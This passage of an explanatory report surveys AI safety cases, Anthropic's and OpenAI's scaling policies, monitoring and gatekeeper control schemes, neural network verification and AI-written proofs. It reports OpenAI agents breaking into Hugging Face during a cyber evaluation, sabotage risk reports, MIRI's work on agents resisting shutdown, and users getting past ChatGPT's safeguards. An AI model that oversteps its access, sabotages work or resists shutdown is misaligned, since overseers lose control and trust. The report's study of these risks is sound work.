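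The safety case was also bound to stop holding. It relied on the model lacking situational awareness, but DeepMind's own engineers were working to increase those abilities because they make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what behaviour would invalidate it.

They made recommendations for both sides:

- Developers should explain which decision a case supports, describe the system and its surroundings, and give trusted reviewers access to confidential evidence.
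- Reviewers should list the possible routes to harm before they read the developer's list, and should try to show that the system is unsafe.
- Both should treat review as an exchange. With closer contact, the team might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information.

The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. They praised it as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. Although some of them had never worked on a safety case and they had little contact with DeepMind, they found serious problems in about four person-months of work, a trivial cost for a company of Google's size.

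Speed is a greater obstacle. The review came out in April 2026, ten months after the June 2025 model card (a short document describing the model) that the team consulted. To finish before release, a review would have to be much faster or start while the developer was still building the model.

### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 as a set of promises to introduce stricter safeguards before going further if a model reached a certain level of capability. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and could not confidently establish a safety margin that the policy had specified for a sixfold increase in scale. It lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

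According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a survey of developers' policies, by 2025 Anthropic's policy required the company to write an "affirmative case" once a model could fully do the job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. The case had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced those risks to acceptable levels.

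The duty came close to taking effect in early 2026. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. The same day it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, but this was not the affirmative case. When Anthropic launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, partly to avoid relying on its judgement about the threshold.

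Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the changes. The new policy has a single threshold for AI research, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The policy does not require Anthropic to write an affirmative case. Instead, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" that a model at this level will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic also removed language implying that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable.

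The old promise to pause was weaker than it sounded. From the second version of the policy, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 still allowed Anthropic to pause, and in April Anthropic amended the text to make this clearer.

### Why did Anthropic change its mind?

Anthropic gave three main reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models knew enough biology to pass most quick tests, so it could no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

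The second reason was that governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a single company might not be able to meet the strictest requirements. In a report, the research organisation RAND described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply with them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

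Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stressed the incentives the old policy created. According to Williams and Freund, it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible companies might take the lead. Karnofsky did not expect regulation strong enough to prevent this.

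The last two reasons support Anthropic's claim that it could not keep all of its old promises on its own. The first reason is a weaker one for abandoning the affirmative case. In a safety case, ambiguous evidence counts against release until the developer has better evidence or stronger safeguards. Anthropic did add safeguards when it was unsure about a threshold, but the burden of proof matters precisely when the evidence is ambiguous.

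Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that it would pause. They also worried that the 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic might now follow it in weakening theirs, without offering anything in return. They wrote that if the underlying problem was that no company could act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

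However, Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and it promised to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. It preferred giving an honest account of what it would do to making a promise it would not keep.

Other, harsher critics argued that the conditional promises had been the whole point of the policy, and that a company that could rewrite a commitment whenever it liked had never really made one. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally and had seen these promises mainly as a route to regulation. But readers who had relied on the older wording had little reason to expect the duty to disappear just as a model approached the threshold.

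### What Anthropic publishes instead

Version 3.0 requires a risk report every three to six months. Unlike in a system card, Anthropic has to explain there how its models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and its safeguards fit together, and then assess the overall risk. It has to give its reasons for continuing to develop and release models, and point out where its safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry. The two duties differ in several ways:

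| | Affirmative case | Risk report |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must write it | Once a model crosses the AI research threshold | Every three to six months |
| Models covered | Those above the threshold | All public models, and internal ones that could add significant risk |
| Risks covered | Misaligned goals | Several kinds of catastrophic risk |
| What Anthropic must show | That it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | How large it thinks the risks are, and why it is going ahead |
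| What happens if the risk is too high | An implied pause | Anthropic may still go ahead if it explains why |

The risk report is broader and comes out regularly, so in some respects Anthropic now has to disclose more. Williams and Freund particularly valued the coverage of internal models, because a model can be dangerous before the public can use it. They knew of no other frontier developer that gave such structured explanations of its decisions to proceed.

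Anthropic still does most of the judging itself. If it decides to go ahead partly because rival models pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Version 3.0 required outside review only if the public report was heavily redacted and the model was "highly capable", meaning that it could take over all the work of big, leading research groups, or make that work much faster, in fields that could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

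Anthropic also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. By April it had met two, one of which was to launch several ambitious security research projects. The goals are not binding, but the company hopes that the embarrassment of missing a public target will push its staff to meet it.

### OpenAI after an accident

OpenAI came to safety cases later. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracked dangerous capabilities, beginning with biology and chemistry. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that staff would write reports before a release, including one on how well the safeguards worked. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, objected that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure the company had to be that the safeguards would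 work, which a safety case must specify.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models it intended to release. In August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

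OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Automated detectors flag anything suspicious for more powerful systems to investigate. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra was the first to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability.

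On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which it called "an aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

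The Chinese-language news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives details of the process, which OpenAI was already introducing internally:

1. The training team writes the case. It covers how the team trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model from other systems and how it monitors the run.
2. Someone else writes a dissent, looking for holes in the case and giving an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
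3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If staff discover something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they start a plan to pause every run that depends on it.

Several of these steps address known weaknesses of safety cases. Leveson feared that writers and reviewers would notice only the evidence for safety, and under this process one person must look for evidence against it and write a dissent. The last step helps keep the case in use after approval. But the senior reviewers work for a company that loses money when they use their veto, and they may be under pressure to keep up with rivals.

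OpenAI has also started to make Anthropic's argument about acting alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI called in a recent post for industry-wide thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

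### Are safety cases worth writing?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers are unlikely to write high-assurance safety cases if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. A high-assurance case would have to show convincingly that the risk of catastrophe was very low. A company racing its rivals would need to stop until researchers had produced that evidence, which they might not know how to do.

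He also doubts that developers should try. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects", meaning it distorts what people believe, and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. An employee who has spent months arguing that a model is safe may find it hard to take a worrying test result seriously, while someone who only has to estimate the risk has less reason to explain the result away.

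Risk reports are closer to what Greenblatt wants, because Anthropic can honestly report a high risk without automatically having to stop. That is also their weakness, because reporting a risk protects nobody unless someone acts on it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan agree that many AI safety cases have been poor, but blame the way AI researchers have applied the method. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Most of the AI literature concentrates on the moment of release. Feakins and colleagues draw an analogy with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development. Tests such as firing birds into an engine are only part of the evidence.

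For an AI model, these earlier decisions might include removing dangerous biology from the training data, or rejecting a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Suppose two developers each have a model that refuses to help with a weapon in all 10,000 test conversations. The first developer removed the relevant material before training, while the second trained its model to refuse after it had learned the material. Anyone who gets around the refusals will get much more from the second model. A safety case that begins with the finished model can easily miss this difference.

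Feakins and colleagues also found a more basic mistake. In one AI example, the writers placed evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument to connect the two. That argument is the main thing a safety case adds to a set of test results. Feakins and colleagues conclude that AI researchers cannot justify safety cases by pointing to other industries that use them unless the researchers also adopt those industries' methods.

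This answers part of Greenblatt's objection, since engineers who start early can still change the design when they find a problem and have less reason to defend it. But it makes the method even heavier, which supports his forecast that companies in a hurry won't use it. It also assumes that the full method works, though in 2020 Habli and two other colleagues called the evidence for the value of safety cases poor.

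DeepMind's case gives some support to both sides. DeepMind listed several reasons why its argument might fail, so the people writing the case could still see some of its problems. But DeepMind did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable, and outsiders found further problems that affected what the case could justify.

### Displacement, dilution or an early stage?

AI developers have adopted weaker versions of the safety case. Complete safety cases are not yet common enough for anything to have displaced them. Google kept the document but lets its own staff judge it. Anthropic kept much of the analysis and dropped the requirement to show that the risk was acceptable. OpenAI adopted several of the procedures while treating a complete case as a distant goal.

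A more hopeful reading is that the method is young. British nuclear engineers wrote safety cases for more than a decade before they began to explain explicitly how the evidence supported the conclusion, and AI researchers have had less than three years. But if this were the whole explanation, developers should be asking more of themselves as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic instead asked less of itself with its affirmative case, even as it was finding it harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold.

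OpenAI's behaviour fits the hopeful reading better. It chose to pause a major training run, which it said set its research back greatly, and then moved towards safety cases. This is partial evidence against the prediction that developers will dilute demanding methods without pressure from law or liability. But OpenAI acted after a public accident, much as chipmakers and oil companies had done, and it paused before it had a safety case, so the pause was not a response to a failed one. Stronger evidence would be a developer blocking a project because its safety case was weak, in a year when nothing had gone wrong.

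## Is formal verification being adopted for AI systems themselves?

No frontier developer has published a proof that a whole model will avoid serious harm. Some researchers think very powerful AI will need something close to such a proof. So far, engineers have proved narrow properties of much smaller neural networks. The main British programme that aimed to go further now focuses on using AI to prove other software secure.

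### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argued that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, they noted, and users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. One of the 17 authors was Jeannette Wing, who had argued for lightweight formal methods in 1996. The group wanted an AI system to come with three things:

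- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect what happens around it
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes
- a verifier, which checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification in the world model, and produces evidence that other people can check.

The guarantee can be absolute or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. The group ranked verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Today's standardised tests of AI models would be at level 2, and the group considered only levels 8 to 10 strong.

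The group also answered the usual complaint about cost by arguing that a developer has to pay for thorough tests again with every new model, but could reuse a good specification and verification tools at much lower cost. Reuse would remove one of the main reasons heavyweight methods lose, but only after somebody had paid for the first specification, and only while it stayed valid.

### A controller for a small power grid

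Suppose a town uses between 60 and 120 megawatts of electricity. A power line can bring in 100, and a local gas plant can produce up to 50. A tiny neural network reads the demand, *D*, and sets the plant's output, *G*. Training has given it this rule:

*G* = 1.2 × max(0, *D* − 95)

| Component | Content |
|---|---|
| World model | Demand stays between 60 and 120, the meter is accurate, the plant produces what the network requests, and the line carries *D* − *G* |
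| Specification | The line never carries more than 100 megawatts |
| Verifier | Has to show that *D* − *G* ≤ 100 for every *D* from 60 to 120 |

The proof has two cases. If *D* is 95 or less, the plant is off and the line carries *D*. If *D* is above 95, the line carries *D* − 1.2 × (*D* − 95), which equals 114 − 0.2*D* and is below 95. The plant never has to produce more than 30.

If the meter sticks at 90 while demand rises to 110, the network leaves the plant off, and the line carries 110 megawatts and overheats. The proof is still correct, but the world model is wrong. The proof also doesn't cover a storm that brings down the line or an intruder who changes the network's settings. It doesn't show that the controller uses gas economically either, because nobody put that in the specification.

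Dalrymple and colleagues therefore wanted a monitor and a backup. In this example, the monitor could compare the meter's reading with the sum of the measured flow on the line and the plant's output. If the two figures disagreed, a simple backup would run the plant at its full 50 megawatts. The line would then carry between 10 and 70 megawatts whatever the meter showed, but the plant would burn more gas.

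They also gave a formula for the remaining uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. A controller that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year. Even if *ε* is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 90 per cent chance of a year without an overload.

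Real grids are much more complicated. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that includes networks that predict how to run a grid cheaply. These networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The verifier searches for the worst violation of four kinds of limit: the balance of power at each junction, the flow on each line, each generator's output and the voltage. But the search covers only demand close to a pattern that already has a known solution, and even those variations in demand don't exactly follow physical laws.

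### Can anyone model the world, or define harm?

Many of the dangers people fear from AI have no known numerical limit like that of a power line. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody has a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that bugs would not make its software fail, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

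Dickson's second objection is that safety is hard to specify. Proving that a DNA-making machine is safe would require somebody to "fully specify what counts as 'harm'" and to predict what any sequence might do to a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation may be even harder to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

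Third, a simulation needs data about its starting state. Researchers at Google produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of data by mapping one-millionth of a human brain.

Dickson adds that if it were practical to prove a drone could never crash, someone would already have done it, because the proof would be so valuable. This argument is weaker than the others because a safety method can be worth far more to the public than to the company that would pay for it.

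Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs that about a million developers use. He likes formal verification and wants it in the mix, but Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, gave three reasons not to rely on it for AI:

- Even a "very small" model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Treating its rounded numbers as exact would make the conclusions irrelevant.
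- A world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.
- Developers could use AI to write verified software instead of building general AI, but that software would lose to machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

Finally, he predicts that more capable products will displace formally verified ones. This would hold even if the proofs were possible, because customers would still choose the more capable product.

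### The case for proving less

Dalrymple and colleagues conceded that "harm" is vague and that proving a chatbot's advice harmless would take a very detailed world model. But they argued that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets outsiders see and dispute them. They also argued that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. Even so, people might not be able to audit such a model. The AI's own model could be spread across billions of parameters, and the group itself expected that models of human behaviour might have to give up either accuracy or clarity.

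A more practical response is to prove narrower things. A critic of Dickson's post complained that it attacked the idea of simulating whole human bodies when the paper also proposed verifying much simpler things, such as that DNA machines cannot make certain pathogens, that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, and that AI chips work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. But Dickson did not invent the more ambitious goal, since the paper also proposed verifying that the "risk of harmful applications" of any DNA sequence was below a set limit.

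Engineers could plausibly prove that the machine's software never lets it assemble a sequence on a given list, because this property can be stated as a comparison between strings of letters. The proof would not stop somebody from obtaining a dangerous sequence that was missing from the list. A specification that the machine never assembles anything harmful would cover that sequence too, but nobody knows how to write it in mathematics.

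Supporters also want engineers to design systems for proof from the start, as Matra's engineers did for the trains on Paris line 14. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of the 17 authors, describes a way to get a provable program from a network that has already been trained. His group used software to analyze a network that had learned to add and to write a Python program that did the same thing. The group then proved that the program added all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. Addition has a short, exact algorithm, and it is not clear that a network's skill at conversation does.

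### What can verifiers prove about a neural network?

The grid controller needed two cases because its one artificial neuron was either off or on. With 300 such neurons, the number of combinations has 91 digits. Verifiers avoid most of them by calculating the range of inputs each neuron could receive. If a neuron is on throughout that range, the verifier can ignore the off case. It splits the problem into separate cases only where it has to.

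No known method verifies every neural network quickly. One of the contest's benchmarks turns random logic puzzles into small networks, so that a verifier can settle the property only by solving the puzzle. Young similarly proves in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that when systems check the meaning of their own outputs, even simplified versions of the problem are NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers have still succeeded on many practical cases.

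In the main part of the 2026 contest, the winning verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The networks and properties included these:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier tries to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone settles into stable flight from a given range of states |
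| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | The label is right throughout a box of numbers that represents paraphrases of a sentence |
| Collision-avoidance adviser for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions for whole ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label of a picture stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
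| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly |

The 94 per cent success rate partly results from how people chose the problems. For example, the researchers who proposed the two vision transformers deliberately made them small and replaced one component. Today's language models are also based on transformers, but these two have only two or three layers and label about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. A language model with a trillion parameters would be more than 13 million times as large.

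The properties being verified are a bigger obstacle than the size of the networks. Most require only that a small change to the input leave the answer unchanged, which is much weaker than a guarantee that a model will not help anyone build a weapon. The sentence classifier comes closest to handling language, since it is meant for tasks such as detecting when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes those numbers as input. The proof also covers only certain ranges of those numbers, so it doesn't apply if somebody phrases the question in a way that falls outside them.

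Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but those networks are less accurate. On a standard set of small photographs, one such network labelled 57 per cent correctly. For 35 per cent of the photographs, the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 8/255 in each colour value would make the network mislabel them. Ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent of the same photographs correctly, so a company that sells image recognition would give up a lot of accuracy to get that proof.

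The verifiers themselves can be wrong. The fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Unlike proof assistants, most of these tools don't yet produce a proof that a small, trusted program could check. The organisers list such proofs as a long-term goal. In 2026 they also had to change the rules for counterexamples because a network's output can fall on either side of a limit depending on how the computer rounds, which supports Hatfield-Dodds's point about rounding.

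The field is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using an AI agent to write the code. Each collision-avoidance problem could once take days to solve, and the contest now allows about two minutes. But the largest network is still VGGNet-16, which was added to the contest in 2022.

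### An earlier mathematical programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, was working on mathematics for safe AI before large language models existed. In the 2010s its researchers studied how an ideal agent should reason, make decisions and accept correction. They mainly wanted to understand such agents and did not promise to prove that any finished system would be safe.

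One problem MIRI's researchers studied concerned an AI that builds a successor. Suppose both AIs act only on what they can prove in the same formal system. The first AI could approve the successor in advance if it could prove that anything the system proves about safety is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, rules this out in general, because a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The first AI could trust a successor that used a weaker system, but each later successor would then need a weaker system than the one before. The researchers found partial solutions but no fully satisfying one.

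They had a similar result with shutdown. In 2015 they tried to specify a goal that would let people switch an agent off without giving the agent a reason to resist or to provoke people into switching it off. None of their proposals met all of their own requirements. Competition from a simpler method didn't cause this failure, which may be temporary.

MIRI's 2016 logical induction algorithm met its theoretical goal but is far too slow to use. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and the researchers proved that these probabilities become reliable in the long run.

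An easier training method displaced formal work on how to give a machine human values. Developers asked people which of a model's answers they preferred, then trained the model to give more answers of that kind. They adopted this method because it needed no definition of good behaviour and improved the product right away. It did not solve the original problem because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, most such data could fit several different sets of underlying preferences, however much of it developers collect.

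In 2017, MIRI started a separate, mostly unpublished line of research, and in 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed. In 2024 it prioritized policy and public communication because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. MIRI never had a working method for AI companies to reject, so its history is weaker evidence than it might seem that lightweight practice displaces formal methods.

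### Britain's test of the idea

The main practical test of guaranteed safe AI is a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple, who led the 2024 proposal, also designed the programme. Its budget is £59 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the first plan, which centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check that another AI acted only within agreed limits. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would create a scientific consensus that people could benefit from the most powerful AI while using it only inside such systems. He compared the choice to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best option only if the others cooperate too. He estimated that the leading players could rationally agree to this route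 if it took less than 15 years and delivered more than 5 per cent of unrestricted AI's potential value along the way.

He organised the work around three claims by sceptics:

| Sceptics' claim | Planned answer | What happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Tools that let experts model and specify their own systems | ARIA expanded this work |
| An AI that provably met a specification would not be competitive | A trained controller that beat unverified ones in simulation | ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work |
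| Nobody would use it, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI | An organisation that used one in its daily operations | ARIA kept this work but turned first to cybersecurity |

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. It had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, but in November 2025 it stopped the selection just before the deadline. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the teams, because many of the abilities they were meant to develop would now arrive "soon by default".

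Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over as director. In May 2026 she published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in which she moved the £18 million to the tools and wrote that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had "become less likely". The programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA made the two changes for different reasons. General-purpose training displaced the specialised machine-learning team because companies were already paying for the same abilities. The problem with gatekeepers was political, since they depended on governments and developers agreeing to a restriction. ARIA could fund research but not require anyone to use the results.

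Cybersecurity suits formal proof much better. Dalrymple's first idea for a test was a verified firewall for connections between sites such as power stations and water plants. Engineers can specify exactly which messages a firewall should let through, and they find out quickly if it fails. Verified components, including seL4, had already withstood determined attacks on real vehicles in an American military programme about a decade ago. One of the vehicles was a helicopter with people on board.

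ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page offers £20 million for three to six teams to build security software that is ready for real use. The teams must produce machine-checked proofs of the software's most important security properties, and other teams will then try to break into it. The plan depends on AI making such proofs much easier to write.

ARIA still sees some role for neural networks. Ammann doubts that anyone can directly prove that a network keeps a power grid stable, so she suggests training a second network to provide a "certificate". This is a quantity that falls whenever the first network acts, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Maurer's proof that a sorting program must stop used the same idea. The verifier then only has to check that the quantity falls everywhere, which is much easier than finding it. The contest's drone problem is of this kind, but it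 uses another small network to approximate the drone's physics, so even a complete proof would apply only to the approximation.

The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's change of course shows that even a well-funded supporter of gatekeepers stopped counting on developers and governments to adopt them in time. The cancellation is not evidence that gatekeepers are technically impossible, because it came before ARIA had paid anyone to build the machine-learning part of one.

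## Will AI make formal proof cheap enough for ordinary use?

ARIA is betting that AI will soon make proofs about software much cheaper. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, went further. That December he forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. His argument had four steps:

1. Companies rarely prove software correct because writing the proofs costs too much. The seL4 team needed about half a person-day for every line of code, and in most systems the bugs cost less than that.
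2. AI models are learning to write proofs. In 2025 an expert still had to guide them, but Kleppmann thought the work could become fully automatic within a few years.
3. It does no harm if an AI invents a bad proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the AI has to try again.
4. AI also writes code that somebody has to check. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

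He expected the difficulty to move to writing the specification, which he thought was far easier than writing a proof by hand. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), from Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, supports the first step of his argument. It notes that very few potential projects were worth the cost of proofs in a proof assistant.

### Mathematicians already use it

The second step has come true fastest in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company formulated its results fully in Lean. In October OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers. About 45 per cent came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena.

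*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check a paper. Kevin Buzzard, who introduced the post, suspected he would not have believed this in 2024.

A reader still has to find out what the Lean code proves. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when all four are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. Xena shows a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this quickly, but the statement of a recent AI-written proof that classifies the finite simple groups is much harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked a central part of them carefully.

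About 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the new tools but warns that a rushed effort to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

Checkers can also have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean accepting a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Kleppmann's third step is still mostly right, since a person or an AI would have to find and exploit such a bug to get a bogus proof accepted.

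### What AI can prove about software

Mathematical theorems usually rely on a shared library of definitions, while each program has its own definitions. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into code, specification and proof. AI's success depends heavily on which of these parts humans supply.

AI does best when it only has to write the proof. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, on Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They deleted the experts' proofs of 4,257 statements and had the agent write new ones, with up to 30 retries for each. It proved all of them in about 380 hours of model time. That is just over five minutes per proof, while an expert can need days for one. The agent also proved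 217 statements about Rust's standard libraries.

The original proofs are public, so the model might have seen them in training. But the agent's proofs mostly differed from the originals, and it also proved 72 statements that nobody had yet proved in Lean. It had more help from the people who built Iris, who had already chosen the definitions and broken the theory into statements small enough to prove.

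The system in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proved every problem in two sets of small programs, at an average cost of $0.62 per problem in one set and $1.30 in the other. People had already supplied the specifications and checked that the code was correct.

When AI has to write the code as well as the proof, large projects are much harder than small ones. *A benchmark for vericoding* (September 2025) reported success rates of 82.2 per cent in the verification language Dafny, 44.2 per cent in Verus and 26.8 per cent in Lean. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) moved from single functions to 43 whole software projects, with up to 90 minutes for each. The best agent met 87 per cent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. In the others, it often lacked a few general facts that many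 of the remaining proofs depended on.

AI does worst when it has to produce the specification, the code and the proof. On the 1,006 programming problems in *VeriContest* (2026), the best model wrote correct code for 97.5 per cent, correct specifications for 57.2 per cent and correct proofs for 13.8 per cent. It got all three right on 6.8 per cent. These figures probably understate what an agent can do, since at least one of the models had only one attempt at each problem and could not learn from the errors the checker reported.

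*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an industrial project at secunet, a German security company, in which AI agents wrote and verified encryption and networking software. The proof tools proved 49,280 separate conditions. Three of the modules took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. A junior developer had spent about six weeks building and proving one of these modules by hand, while the AI version took about six hours of supervision. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, though this rests on a single comparison.

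The agents proved less than the total suggests. For a few components, such as the standard AES cipher, they proved that the code computes the right result. For most of the others, they proved only that the code would not fail while running, for example by reading outside its memory.

*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) still calls model fees prohibitively high, and notes that verifying seL4 involves about 70,000 proof goals. A rough calculation is more encouraging. On one set of 300 goals, many of them from C programs, the system built by Yao and colleagues proved 268 at an average of $0.90 each. At that price, 70,000 goals would cost $63,000, about 1 per cent of the cost of 20 person-years at $300,000 each. But the average leaves out the 32 goals the system could not prove, and one missing proof can leave a whole guarantee unsupported.

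### A correct proof of the wrong thing

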